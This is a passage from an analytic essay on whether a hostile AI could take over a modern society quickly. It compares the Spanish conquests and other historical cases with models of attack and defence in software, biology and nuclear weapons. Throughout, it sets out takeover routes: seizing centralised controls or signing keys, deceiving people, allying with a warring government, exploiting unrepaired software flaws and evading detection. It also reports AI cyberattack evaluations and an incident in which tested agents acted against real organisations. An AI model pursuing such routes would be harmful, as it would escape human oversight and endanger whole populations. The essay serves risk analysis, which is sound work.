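They also disagreed about how much a society weakens when it loses 90 percent of its population. Kokotajlo assumed that it loses about 90 percent of its strength. For a small force facing a society 10,000 times its size, disease would then cut the disadvantage to 1,000 times, and victory would still be remarkable. Barnett thought that a society with 90 percent of its people dead has more or less ceased to exist, because nobody knows who is in command. He could imagine an Inca expedition capturing Madrid if Spain had suffered such losses. Another reader suggested that, on Barnett's view, the loss of strength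 would be 99.9 percent or more.

In the ratio form, how much disease explains depends on how much of their strength the defenders lose to it. Suppose the attackers have a strength of 1, the defenders have 10,000 and m is 1. The attackers' chance of winning is then 0.0001. If disease removes 90 percent of the defenders' strength, that chance rises to 0.001, so disease explains very little. If it removes 99.9 percent, the chance rises to 0.09, and disease explains a great deal.

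However, the 90 percent figure describes the population decline over many decades and several epidemics, not just during the conquests. Kokotajlo thinks the first epidemics killed nearer to half, which is comparable to the Black Death in fourteenth-century Europe. He predicted that small groups of outsiders had not taken over European states during the plague, and he seems to be correct. This is an imperfect test because the plague was also killing Europe's neighbours, and none of them had an immune army that could invade.

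In Mexico, at least, the timing of the smallpox epidemic is also a problem for Barnett's argument. Smallpox arrived in 1520 with a Spanish force sent to arrest Cortés, and reached Tenochtitlan after he had been driven out. It also killed many of his allies. Kokotajlo concluded that without the disease Cortés would certainly have had more than a 10 percent chance of winning, and possibly more than 50 percent. He had added a caveat to his post saying that small forces can win "in times of chaos & disruption", but withdrew it after reading more. Macmillan's *Spaniards Conquer Indian Empires*, however, attributes the fall of the city as much to smallpox as to military resources and strategy.

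Disease may have mattered most after the Spaniards had won. They broke their treaties with their allies and came to dominate them too, although the allies had outnumbered them by about a hundred to one during the siege. Kokotajlo allows that the epidemics might have made this possible. A hostile AI might likewise win quickly and then need something quite different to keep control. If it relied on a pandemic, a society that could make vaccines within days would be much harder to hold down than sixteenth-century Mexico was.

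### Which societies resisted best

The Portuguese did much worse against China than against Indian Ocean ports. Ming fleets defeated them off the southern coast in 1521 and 1522, and the Chinese soon began copying Portuguese guns. This fits the idea that more advanced societies are harder to conquer.

Bengal does not fit this pattern. The province was one of the richest in the world, with a large army and plenty of artillery. In 1757 Robert Clive of the British East India Company, a private corporation, led about 3,000 soldiers, most of them Indian, against Bengal's army of about 50,000 at Plassey. He had already made a secret deal with Mir Jafar, who commanded a large part of the opposing army. Mir Jafar's men stood aside, Clive won, and Mir Jafar became ruler. The Company made £2.5 million from the victory and Clive made £234,000. In 1765, after another war, the Company gained the right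 to collect Bengal's taxes.

Technology does little to explain the British victory at Plassey. Indian armies were ahead in some respects, and the British later copied rockets from the southern Indian state of Mysore. Bengal lost because one man could keep much of its army out of the battle.

Japan was far behind the United States in weapons when Commodore Matthew Perry arrived with his warships in 1853, but it kept its independence. Its government fell in 1868, but to Japanese rivals, and within about fifty years of Perry's arrival Japan had an industrial economy and a modern navy that defeated Russia's. Kokotajlo suggests that knowledge helped Japan stay independent. The government had followed events abroad through Dutch and Chinese traders, and the Dutch had warned it that Perry was coming. Its leader also stayed well away from the Americans, whereas the Aztec and Inca emperors had met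 the Spanish in person. Kokotajlo doubts that knowledge was the main reason, and Perry was seeking a treaty rather than conquest.

Japan shows that defenders can close a large gap by copying their rivals' technology. But Japan needed decades, and defenders facing a fast AI takeover would have months at most. The Chinese gun-makers are a more encouraging example because they already had foundries and gunpowder, so they had much less to learn.

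The **Mapuche** of southern Chile had no emperor, capital city or standing army. They lived in independent communities and chose war leaders when they needed them. The Inca had failed to conquer them, and the Spaniards, who began founding towns in their territory around 1550, did little better. A Mapuche leader named Lautaro had seen how the Spaniards fought while he was a servant of their governor. In 1553 his forces killed the governor. The Mapuche acquired horses, and after an uprising in 1598 they drove the Spaniards out of seven towns. They kept most of their independence until Chile occupied their land in the 1880s.

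A critic in the discussion of Kokotajlo's predictions similarly argues that the Maya were harder to conquer than the Aztecs because they were fragmented. The last independent Maya kingdom held out until 1697. But southern Chile and the Maya forests were also difficult places to fight and had less gold and silver to attract soldiers, which may also explain why both regions were hard to conquer.

### Organisation as a weakness

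The Inca Empire was far better organised than the Mapuche. It had thousands of miles of roads, full storehouses and officials who carried out orders from the capital. That organisation let Atahualpa gather 40,000 men, but it also let whoever held him captive give orders to the empire. His soldiers kept their distance for fear of getting him killed, and his subjects brought the ransom. The roads probably also helped smallpox spread.

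The Mapuche had no single ruler whom a conqueror could capture and who could surrender for all of them. If one army needs a month to subdue each of 100 independent communities, the campaign will take more than eight years, even if no community rebels after being subdued. If all 100 obey one ruler, an army that captures that ruler might finish in an afternoon. Centralisation therefore affects the speed of a takeover more than almost anything else in these cases.

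Capturing a ruler works only while people keep obeying him. The Aztecs stopped obeying their captive emperor and chose a new one, and Cortés had to fight for their capital street by street. Division does not always protect a society either. The Aztec Empire's many unwilling subjects and neighbours supplied most of Cortés's army.

A more technologically advanced society may be either more or less centralised. A country could run its whole power grid from one control room, or let each town run its own solar panels and batteries. The single control room may be more efficient and allow a faster response to an ordinary emergency, but an AI that got into it would control the whole grid. Unlike Inca officials, who could decide that a captured emperor no longer spoke for them, a robot that accepts any correctly signed command will also accept commands from someone who has stolen the signing key.

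### What a conqueror needs to bring

Cortés had the products of an advanced society with him but not the society itself. In *Cultural accumulation*, the AI researcher Katja Grace (2020) considered someone with even less, a person from today sent back about a thousand years. Some of her acquaintances had been discussing whether such a person could take over the world, and she found it implausible.

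Her reason is that most modern technology depends on many layers of other technology. A bicycle expert sent back to the year 1200 might build something out of wood, leather and cast iron, but perhaps not a bicycle anyone would pay for. A microwave-oven engineer would make no progress. Even if all of 2020 society went back without its equipment, it might struggle, because people know how to make modern things with modern tools. Each generation passes on the instructions that work best with its own tools and forgets many of the older ones.

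Two readers bet $500 on whether one of them could work out how a bicycle is made without looking it up. They called off the bet because it was hard to tell whether his videos were detailed enough to prove he could. Another reader pointed out that steel was so expensive in the Middle Ages that a commoner's life savings might buy about a kilogram, and that most people had to farm to survive. He guessed that even a medieval society with all of today's knowledge would need three to ten generations to catch up.

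Kokotajlo replied that a conqueror can start only slightly ahead of the neighbours, conquer them, and use their resources to conquer the next region, without having to catch up with the present. Cortés used local labour for much of his conquest. His shipbuilder, Martín López, had the people of Tlaxcala build the fleet for the lake, reusing scarce parts from the ships that had brought the Spaniards to Mexico. Cortés's allies made improved spears to his instructions. His men built a trebuchet, though its first stone went straight up and landed on the machine, and they made gunpowder from local materials.

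The discussion then turned, in effect, to whether a higher level of technology helps the attacker. Kokotajlo thought that world conquest would be harder the further back the time traveller went, because slow transport makes it hard to reach everyone. Conquest might take twenty years or less starting in 1700, but two hundred starting in the Stone Age. Another reader thought it would be easier in earlier times, provided that people already knew how to work metal, because the gap in knowledge would be larger. A ruler in 1700, such as Louis XIV, would soon hear of the newcomer's inventions and copy them.

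Both effects are probably real. Better transport and communication let an attacker reach more people sooner, and a better-equipped society copies new weapons more quickly. Which effect is larger can change over time. Between 1200 and 1900, ships, railways and telegraphs made distant places much easier to reach. Messages already cross the world in under a second, so further progress can't speed them up much, although more robots would let an attacker do more from a distance.

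Readers also argued about what it means to control the world. A king whose letters take six months to reach India can't prevent his governor from misunderstanding him, selling weapons to an enemy or starting a war. Kokotajlo answered that European empires had these problems and the people they conquered still lost. An AI with modern communications would have far less trouble, since it could correct a subordinate within seconds. Faster communication is one way technological progress clearly helps a conqueror turn a quick victory into lasting control.

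### How far the comparison goes

Kokotajlo denies that he picked unusual cases. After thinking of Cortés and Pizarro, he predicted that he would find a similar conqueror in the same period, which is how he discovered Afonso. He also writes that the conquistadors had few failures to set against their successes, but some of those failures were spectacular. Pánfilo de Narváez, whom Cortés had defeated in Mexico, marched into Florida in 1528 with about 300 men, and four of them survived. The successes were also not independent, because Pizarro copied Cortés. This evidence is enough to refute the claim that a small force can never topple a large state quickly, but far too little to estimate how often one would succeed.

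The Aztecs and the Inca had never met Europeans, whereas people have been building AI systems, testing them and reading about their misbehaviour for years. That should make a surprise like Pizarro's less likely. But the AI may still have the advantage in knowledge. Cortés knew almost nothing about Mexico when he landed, while an AI trained on human writing would know an enormous amount about the people it was trying to deceive and about how earlier conquerors deceived people.

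The conquistadors also needed a great deal of local help. Readers raised this objection in the comments on Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter on decisive advantage. Kokotajlo later replied that an AI would have human allies too. He suggested that its takeover might look like a world war between groups of people, with the AI advising one side and somehow in charge at the end. Christiano was more sceptical in the same discussion. He thought that AI was better suited to productive work than to war, and that governments were more likely to confiscate a very successful AI company's property than the company was to steal everyone else's. He also expected the world to be better prepared by the time human-level AI looked plausible.

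When Cortés reached Tlaxcala in 1520, his men were exhausted and many were wounded, and his Tlaxcalan allies could have killed them all. They helped him because they hated the Aztecs and expected to share in the victory. A government losing a war might accept an AI's help for much the same reason, to avoid defeat by an existing enemy, even if it knew how badly the alliance turned out for Tlaxcala.

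## Attack and defence as technology improves

The Spaniards had horses and steel that the people they attacked lacked, whereas an AI attempting a takeover in a modern society would share most of its technology with the defenders. An advance that reaches both sides can still favour one of them, because some tools are more useful for attacking than for defending. The comparison here is between lower and higher levels of shared technology, with the ratio of the two sides' efforts held fixed.

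### Inventions that could destroy a society

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back, since a technology can't be uninvented. Most balls drawn so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

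His example is a world in which nuclear bombs are easy to make. A real bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. If a battery and some household materials had been enough, no government could have kept the secret for long. If ten million people could each destroy a city and only one in 100,000 wanted to, a hundred cities would be lost.

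The hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

- States can't watch people closely enough to reliably prevent an illegal act, even one that almost everybody opposes.
- Countries have no reliable way to solve global problems together when their vital security interests are at stake.
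- People have many different motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom counts civilisation as devastated if at least 15 percent of the world's population dies or world output falls by more than half for over a decade. Whether a technology could do this much damage depends on how easy it is to use and how much harm each use does. Civilisation might cope if five semi-skilled people could build one small nuclear bomb in a year, but probably not if the same effort could produce a disease capable of killing billions. Bostrom treats the vulnerable world hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

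A more advanced society may be easier to destroy, but that doesn't make it easier to control. An attacker who destroys a city can't control the people it has killed. If an AI still depended on tens of millions of human workers, such an attack would also kill people who keep its power stations running. The AI could threaten destruction instead, but a weapon that is easy for it to make may also be easy for its opponents to make. After taking over, it would have to stop everyone who resented its rule from making one.

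The hypothesis matters for takeover mainly because of its remedy. Bostrom argues that a general defence against black balls would require extremely effective policing and global governance, including constant worldwide surveillance. An AI that gained control of such a system would have much of what it needed to rule. Pizarro similarly gained the use of the Inca Empire's officials by capturing its emperor.

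### When more effort on both sides helps the defender

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, give a more hopeful answer. They found that in some simple models, extra spending by both sides helps the attacker at first and the defender later. People often describe the balance between attack and defence as a fixed ratio, but in these models, six million dollars of attack may not overcome two million of defence even if three million overcomes one.

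One of their models is an invasion across a border with ten crossings. At most one unit of troops can usefully fight at each crossing, and an attacker needs twice the defender's numbers to break through. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it spreads its troops evenly. If both sides have one unit, the attacker sends all of it to one crossing, meets a tenth of a unit, and gets 0.8 of a unit through. If both have three units, 1.2 units get through. If both have five, the defender has half a unit at every crossing, which is enough to stop the attacker everywhere. France had a similar gap in its defences in 1940. It had not extended the Maginot Line along its border with Belgium, partly because of the cost, and the German plan exploited this.

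Their other main model concerns flaws in software. An attacker can use a flaw only if it finds the flaw and the defender does not. If the software has N flaws, the attacker finds A of them and the defender finds D, then on average:

Usable flaws = A × (N − D) / N

Suppose there are ten flaws, and the defender repairs the ones it finds. If each side finds one at random, the attacker has a usable flaw nine times out of ten. If each finds five, the defender has probably repaired about half of the attacker's five, which leaves the attacker 2.5 usable flaws on average. If each finds all ten, the attacker has none left. The table adds a case in which the attacker searches twice as well as the defender and another in which half of the defender's repairs come too late.

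| Flaws the defender finds | Usable flaws, equal search | Usable flaws, attacker searches twice as well | Usable flaws, equal search and half the repairs late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 2.1 | 4.2 | 2.55 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 5 | 3.75 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 2 | 4.8 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The important case for an AI takeover is an attacker that is better than the defenders at finding flaws. While the defenders know of few flaws, an AI that searches twice as well finds twice as many it can use, but once they have found and repaired every flaw, its greater skill doesn't help it. A high enough level of technology could therefore cancel the advantage of a more capable agent, at least in this domain.

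Slow repair removes this benefit. The formula treats a flaw as harmless once the defender has found it, but somebody also has to write and install a repair. If only half the repairs arrive in time, the number of usable flaws keeps rising as search tools improve, until both sides have found all ten. When both sides search equally well, better tools eventually reduce the number of usable flaws only if the defender repairs more than half of what it finds before the attacker strikes.

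A defender who finds nearly every flaw may still not be safe. If each side independently finds nine of the ten flaws in a system, the attacker has a 90 percent chance of finding the one the defender missed. The defender's work therefore makes almost no difference against a thief who needs only one way in. An AI attempting a takeover would need to get into many different systems, so the average number of flaws per system matters more to it, unless the remaining flaw is in software that everybody uses.

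The model also assumes that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated and that no new flaws appear. Garfinkel and Dafoe point out that automated tools might often find the same flaws, which would help the defender. But a new AI might find kinds of flaw that older tools miss, and programmers add flaws whenever they write new software. Defenders would have to find and fix the large majority of flaws faster than new ones appeared.

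When Garfinkel and Dafoe wrote, the world seemed far from that point. The security researcher Eric Rescorla had argued that attackers rarely rediscover the flaws that defenders find, and the most sophisticated study available supported him, though not conclusively. The model predicts that rediscovery will be rare when both sides have found only a small share of the flaws. If they had still found only a small share when AI began finding flaws in large numbers, attackers could expect to gain first.

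### Where the defender never catches up

In models like these, the defender eventually wins only if it can hold any point it fully covers, it has the resources to cover every point, and covering every point is enough to make the whole attack fail.

Garfinkel and Dafoe think missile defence fails this test. Suppose a ship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile, each interceptor has a 50 percent chance of stopping its target, and every missile that gets through hits. If ten missiles are fired at the ship, five hit on average, and if a hundred are fired, fifty hit. A ship might survive five hits but not fifty. In principle the ship could fill the sky with interceptors, but they would get in each other's way. Defensive drones might do better, because they can hover, coordinate their movements and attack one target after another, but Garfinkel and Dafoe are far from certain of this.

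The pattern also describes what happens when both sides get more of what they already have. But technology can also change the nature of existing weapons or create new forms of conflict, such as attacks on computer networks. A society might repair almost every flaw in its office software and then fill its homes with robots that run on new software with new flaws. Technological progress could therefore bring a series of dangerous periods, each ending as the defenders catch up, and a very advanced society would be safe only if it no longer added new targets faster than it could secure them.

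Software, biology and nuclear weapons differ mainly in what each side has to do, and how quickly it can do it.

| Domain | What the attack depends on | What the defence depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Finding flaws, which computers can do quickly | Finding the same flaws and installing repairs |
| Biology | A disease that spreads by itself | Trials, factories and delivery to each person |
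| Nuclear weapons | Destroying all of the other side's weapons at once | Keeping enough weapons hidden to retaliate |

### Software

Software comes closest to the hopeful model because attackers and defenders can both work at machine speed. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) consider a scenario in which AI systems automate AI research and compress years of progress into months. They think threats and defences in largely digital domains could both speed up and keep pace with each other.

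Tests of AI systems have so far measured attack much better than defence. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran the test and recorded success in 3 of 10 attempts. In May, AISI reported that a newer version had succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. Ten attempts are too few to measure Mythos Preview's improvement precisely. The newer version of Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete a simulated attack on an industrial control system, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

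Neither simulation had active defenders or the defensive software that companies often use. The networks were small, and the model started with access to them. It was also not penalised for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI therefore could not say for sure whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system. In the formula, these tests raise A while holding D at zero, so they can't show which side gains when both improve. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that AISI is building harder tests with active defences.

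Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from public release so that some defenders could use it before attackers could. Its Project Glasswing gave early access to large technology, security and financial organisations. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* reports that the Linux Foundation and 40 organisations that build or maintain critical software infrastructure also joined. The aim was to secure the most important software before similar tools became widely available.

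*AI-powered cyber threats* (2026), by the law firm Clyde & Co, reports Anthropic's statement that the model found thousands of previously unknown flaws in critical software and that selected partners are helping to review, disclose and repair them. This is good evidence that defenders can use the same model to find flaws. But nobody knows how many flaws remain, so those found might be most of the serious ones or a small fraction. These two cases have opposite consequences in the table above.

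Repair is probably the harder problem. *Organizational Security Resource Estimation via Vulnerability Queueing* (2026) cites research showing that companies often take weeks to months to install repairs. Since freely downloadable models have been about four months behind the best ones, a slow company could use up its head start on a single round of repairs. The paper also cites work in which equal use of AI by attackers and defenders can increase successful break-ins, because it speeds up the race between repairing a flaw and exploiting it.

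Suppose a company learns of eight flaws a week and can repair ten, so it has no lasting backlog. If AI quadruples the number of flaws it learns of but its staff still repair ten a week, the backlog grows by 22 a week and passes 1,100 within a year. Anyone who steals the list of unrepaired flaws may then learn much more about the company's weaknesses than before.

*A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) models a similar imbalance. When AI makes attackers four times as fast but defenders no faster, the expected number of open flaws rises substantially. In a later model, from *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026), the number of attackers targeting a flaw can also grow for as long as it stays open. If that number doubled every week, a flaw with one attacker at the start would have 16 after four weeks and 256 after eight. In this model, discovery and repair are separate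 bottlenecks, so AI that improves only one of them may leave defenders behind.

AI can write repairs as well as find flaws, but people often delay installing them. A hospital can't restart its equipment in the middle of an operation, and a factory may want to test an update for a month before trusting it. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that human organisations could hold defenders back even in this domain. Fully automatic updates would remove much of the delay, but they could also let an attacker take over millions of ordinary computers through one software update, a danger RAND saw in robots.

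Detection matters too, since defenders can sometimes contain an intrusion before they know which flaw allowed it. In July 2026, agents that AISI was testing began acting against real organisations, and the institute contained the incident within roughly an hour of discovering it. An AI attempting a takeover would try to delay detection.

### Biology

Chan and colleagues expect AI to speed up biological threats more than countermeasures. AI could help design both viruses and vaccines, but a virus copies and spreads itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to each person.

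Suppose infections double every five days, and that a vaccine takes 30 days to design and another 100 to test, produce and deliver. An AI that designed it instantly would save 30 days, or six doublings, so the outbreak would be 64 times smaller when the vaccine arrived. That is a large benefit. But the other 100 days leave time for 20 doublings, enough for one case to become about a million. If trials and production took ten days instead, there would be time for only two doublings. (Real outbreaks slow down as people recover or avoid each other, so these figures exaggerate the growth.)

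The effect of technological progress therefore depends on which technology improves. Better AI with the same factories and hospitals favours the attacker, because it speeds up only the part of the defence that was already fastest. Better factories, faster trials and cleaner indoor air favour the defender. A society could be very advanced in computing and still have to wait months for a vaccine. Chan and colleagues also worry that AI models with strong biological skills might arrive before adequate safeguards against misuse.

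Even a successful biological attack would be a poor way to gain control while the AI still needed human workers, because the AI could not easily limit the disease to its opponents. Biological weapons are therefore more useful for a takeover in a highly automated society, unless that society's medicine has advanced as far as its robotics.

### Nuclear weapons

No country can reliably stop a large nuclear attack, but a country may be able to deter one if it could still retaliate afterwards, which strategists call a second-strike capability. The United States and the Soviet Union both had a reasonably secure one by the mid-1960s. Before then, Bostrom notes, American war plans leaned much more towards striking first in a crisis. Submarines were especially important to this change, because an attacker had practically no chance of finding them all.

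As nuclear technology matured, striking first thus became less advantageous, even though the weapons became far more numerous and powerful. Nuclear weapons also let a weaker country resist a stronger one. In a November 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy research organisation, pointed out that the American economy is about 15 times as large as Russia's. Yet the United States has limited power over Russia on matters Russia cares about enough to risk nuclear war.

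This could change again. Bostrom imagines a "safe first strike", in which submarines are easy to track and missile launches are hard to detect. Each side would then have a strong reason to attack first. In the interview, Winter-Levy and his colleague Nikita Lalwani discussed whether AI could make a first strike safe by helping a country find and destroy every enemy weapon, disable the networks that carry the order to retaliate, or build a much better missile defence.

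They think all of these would be very hard to do with enough certainty. A search for submarines covers tens of millions of square miles of noisy ocean, and seawater blocks radar. One submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so an attacker has to find every submarine. If ten are at sea and the attacker has an independent 95 percent chance of destroying each, the chance of destroying them all is only about 60 percent. Missile launchers on trucks may be easier targets, since AI can search satellite images much faster than people can. But the defender can respond with decoys, netting over roads and faster trucks, none of which requires technology as advanced as the attacker's.

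The attacker could test each part of its plan, but it also can't rehearse the whole plan against the real enemy. Lalwani doubts that a president told that an AI had located every Chinese weapon would be certain enough to act on that claim.

A very fast takeoff would give defenders less time to respond. Winter-Levy says the outcome depends on how quickly AI progress turns into a military advantage compared with how quickly other states adapt. Rivals would see a country covering the ocean with sensors and have time to react, but they might not notice if its advantage came from better analysis of data it already had. Even then, he expects some limits to remain, because armed forces would need time to test the new systems and change their plans.

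Some of these limits would constrain an AI less than a government. A hostile AI would not need to convince a president or worry about public opinion. But it would start without nuclear weapons and would have to gain control of some, or of the people who command them, before it could attempt a first strike.

Nuclear retaliation also requires a target. If an AI seized one country, other nuclear powers could threaten the power stations and data centres there, which would make it hard for the AI to conquer the rest of the world quickly. Once its copies had spread to many countries, retaliation would face the same problem as sabotage. Nuclear weapons therefore protect much better against an AI that rules a rival state than against one that is taking over several states from within.

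### One success or several

An attacker that only wants to destroy can attack whichever domain has the weakest defence, but one that wants control usually has to succeed in several. It may need to capture computer networks, overcome or win over armed forces, and keep the economy running.

Suppose the defence in each of three domains has a 90 percent chance of holding, independently of the others. The chance that at least one fails is 27 percent, but the chance that all three fail is 0.1 percent. Each new kind of weapon adds a way a society might be destroyed, but a would-be ruler also has to overcome each additional independent defence. Technological progress could therefore make devastation more likely and a fast takeover less likely.

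This only works if the defences are independent, and technological progress may make them less so. In 1960, somebody who broke into a computer could not use it to run a factory or give orders to an army. As software comes to control vaccine production, power stations, robots and military communications, a single software failure can affect all of them. If the three defences always failed together, the chance of losing all three would be 10 percent, a hundred times higher than if they failed independently. As a society connects more of its machinery, its safety depends more on whether defenders can repair software faster than an AI can exploit it.

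## How much a new system has to master

Advanced technology might also make a fast takeover less likely because a new AI would have more to master, and so should need longer to become dangerous. To beat the defenders, an AI needs technology at least as good as theirs, and mastering that technology takes more than reading about it. For example, a flaw in a power company's software is of limited use to an attacker who doesn't understand power grids. The people who run the grid have spent years learning which alarms matter and which repairs can wait, and a new AI would have to learn this too before it could run the grid as well as they do.

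This comparison keeps the AI's learning ability fixed and increases the amount of technology around it. The effect depends heavily on what the AI already knows when it attempts a takeover. If it starts with almost no knowledge, as a child does, a more complicated society will delay it for longer. If its developers have already trained it on most of what people have written, the extra delay could be small.

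### The burden of knowledge

The best evidence that technology gets harder to master concerns inventors. In *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"*, the economist Benjamin Jones (2009) argued that as knowledge accumulates, each generation of inventors has more to learn before it can add anything new. Inventors can respond by studying for longer or by specializing, but specialists need colleagues who know the rest.

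Jones gives the invention of the microprocessor as an example. Ted Hoff had the idea and Stan Mazor joined him, but neither really knew how to turn their design into a working chip. According to the history Jones quotes, probably only one person in the world did, the engineer Federico Faggin.

To see whether this was typical, Jones studied 2.1 million patents granted in the United States between 1975 and 1999. He found three trends:

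- The average number of inventors per patent rose from 1.73 to 2.33, an increase of 35 percent.
- The average age at which people patented their first invention rose by 0.66 years per decade.
- Inventors working alone became less likely to switch fields between one patent and the next. Jones interprets this as a 6 percent increase in specialisation per decade.

The figure for age is the least certain, because Jones could find birth dates for only about a quarter of the inventors he looked up, and those inventors were not a random sample. But a companion paper, *Age and Great Invention* (Jones, 2010), found that the average age at which people produced notable inventions also rose steadily over the past century.

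Fields that build on more earlier work have larger teams. Drug patents average 2.91 inventors, while patents for amusement devices average 1.41. Yet in almost every field, people patent their first invention at about 29, so those in fields with more to learn don't seem to study for much longer. They learn a smaller part of the field and rely on colleagues for the rest.

This fits Sandberg's point that growing knowledge forces people to specialise. He adds that a small group can hire the specialists it lacks, but then it is no longer small. Tomasik also quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who says a project aiming to be much better at learning would have to be better at hundreds of specific kinds of learning. In nine years of AI research, Hanson never saw the choice among reasonable overall designs make a huge difference. Getting many details right mattered much more. If he is right, one clever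 idea is unlikely to make an AI good at everything.

Language models are some evidence against Hanson's view, because one general training method has produced systems that can write software, translate and answer medical questions. But AI companies also spend a lot on data for particular skills, which is closer to what he described.

The burden of knowledge is also much lighter for an AI than for people. Jones's argument depends on people being born knowing little, learning slowly and being unable to transfer their knowledge directly. A copy of an AI system knows everything the original knew, so developers have to train the system only once, whereas people have to train a new engineer every time an old one retires.

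The growth in team size is also small compared with the number of copies an AI could run. If teams kept growing at the rate Jones found, the average team would have about eight people after another century. An AI that could run thousands of copies of itself could fill all eight roles with a small fraction of them. The growth of knowledge might therefore hinder human defenders without AI of their own more than it hinders the attacker.

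### Using a tool and inventing one

Jones studied inventors, but using a tool is often much easier than inventing it. In Katja Grace's example, a microwave-oven engineer could make nothing useful in the Middle Ages. The same engineer could have heated soup there if someone had brought a working oven and a generator.

How much an AI has to master depends on its plan. To win with a weapon that nobody else has, it must know enough to invent one. To take over robots that already work, it needs to know how to give them orders, which the manufacturer has probably tried to make easy.

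Stopping a machine also takes less knowledge than running it. An AI could shut down a chemical plant by switching off the pumps, but to run the plant safely for a year, it would need to understand leaks, impurities, worn seals and the habits of the suppliers. An AI needs this kind of knowledge to keep control for long, although the human staff could provide it for as long as they obeyed.

### Knowledge that people have written down

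In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom suggested that once an AI could read as well as a person, it might quickly absorb the knowledge in libraries and on the internet. He called this material, which machines can copy but not understand, a "content overhang". On this view, an AI's jump in ability would be larger in a more advanced society, which has more knowledge for it to absorb.

Tomasik replied that weaker systems would absorb the material first, which is roughly what happened. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from the research organisation Forethought, says that the best language models of 2019 were barely coherent, but by early 2023 the best models could answer questions with more general knowledge than any living person. That was a large change for four years, but several companies were making the same progress and people could try each new model. Most of the overhang in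 public text had been used up before any AI could attempt a takeover.

Some written knowledge remains unused, including company records, military secrets and engineers' unpublished notes. An AI that broke into a manufacturer's archive might read in a day what would take a new employee years.

A model can also store knowledge that it can't use well. According to the same paper, the best models of early 2023 had enormous general knowledge but did little better than random guessing on science questions that required a lot of reasoning. Later models outscored people with doctorates. These results suggest that knowledge already inside a model can become much more useful when the model's reasoning improves, so today's models may still have read many facts that they can't yet apply.

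### Knowledge that people have not written down

Experienced workers know many things they have never written down and might struggle to explain, such as how a cell culture looks when it is about to die or how hard to tighten a particular bolt. This tacit knowledge may be the largest obstacle for an AI that has read everything.

In a randomised trial published in 2026, Hong and colleagues had 153 novices work in a biology laboratory, with or without AI, to test whether it could help beginners over this obstacle. Of those with AI, 5.2 percent completed the whole series of tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of those without it. If the groups were about equal in size, that is roughly four people against five. The AI did not turn beginners into competent biologists, but with so few successes the trial can't rule out a moderate benefit or a moderate harm.

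The trial used models from mid-2025, and newer ones may be better teachers. Nobody seems to have published a similar trial with models from 2026. The participants were also beginners, so the trial is better evidence about whether AI can replace laboratory skill than about whether an AI attempting a takeover could hire trained technicians, or deceive them about what they were making.

Technological progress may also reduce the amount of tacit knowledge. A factory loses much of a welder's skill when the welder retires, but it can copy a welding robot's program to other robots. Advanced factories also record temperatures, vibrations and faults that workers once judged by ear or touch. In a fully automated economy, nearly all practical skill would be in software, which an AI with access could copy. Mastering a society's technology might therefore get harder for a long time, then easier as machines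 take over the last skilled jobs.

### How long experiments take

An AI that needs knowledge nobody has yet must get it from the world, and many experiments take time however clever the experimenter is. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, gives the example of Archimedes, who despite his brilliance could not have discovered relativity because he lacked algebraic notation, calculus and precise measurements of the speed of light.

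Luuk uses the example to show that intelligence can't replace knowledge. But it also shows how a more advanced society can help a newcomer, since an equally brilliant mathematician born in 1880 would have had all of those things from the start. A more advanced society likewise gives an AI more knowledge to build on, as well as more to catch up with.

Luuk also built a simulation in which an agent becomes more capable by testing hypotheses. Some hypotheses are useful, some are worthless, and some become available only after the agent has confirmed others. The agent's intelligence, β, is the probability that it picks the best hypothesis available. Otherwise it picks one at random. If r is the fraction of available hypotheses that are useful, then:

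P(the next test is useful) = β + (1 − β)r

Suppose a superintelligent agent has a β of 0.9, an ordinary agent has a β of 0.1, and one hypothesis in ten is useful. The superintelligent agent picks a useful one 91 percent of the time and the ordinary agent 19 percent of the time, which makes the superintelligent agent 4.8 times as fast. Its advantage rises toward a limit of 9 times (0.9 / 0.1) as useful hypotheses become rarer, and disappears if every hypothesis is useful.

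For both agents, a test takes one unit of time in the simulation's digital world and 100 in its physical world. Even an agent that always picked the best hypothesis needed 902 units to finish in the physical world, compared with 9.4 in the digital one.

Luuk concludes that governments should focus on restricting what AI systems know and control, rather than on how intelligent they are. The results only weakly support restricting knowledge. The physical world was slow mainly because Luuk assumed that tests there took 100 times as long. The simulations in which agents started with little knowledge also had more worthless hypotheses, so they can't isolate the effect of missing knowledge. When tests were quick, starting with less knowledge didn't seem to slow the best agents down. The superintelligent agent needed 12 or 13 tests when it started with 70 percent of the knowledge. The perfect agent,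 which was at most 12 percent faster, finished in 9.4 units when it started with 10 percent. The problems also differed in other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive.

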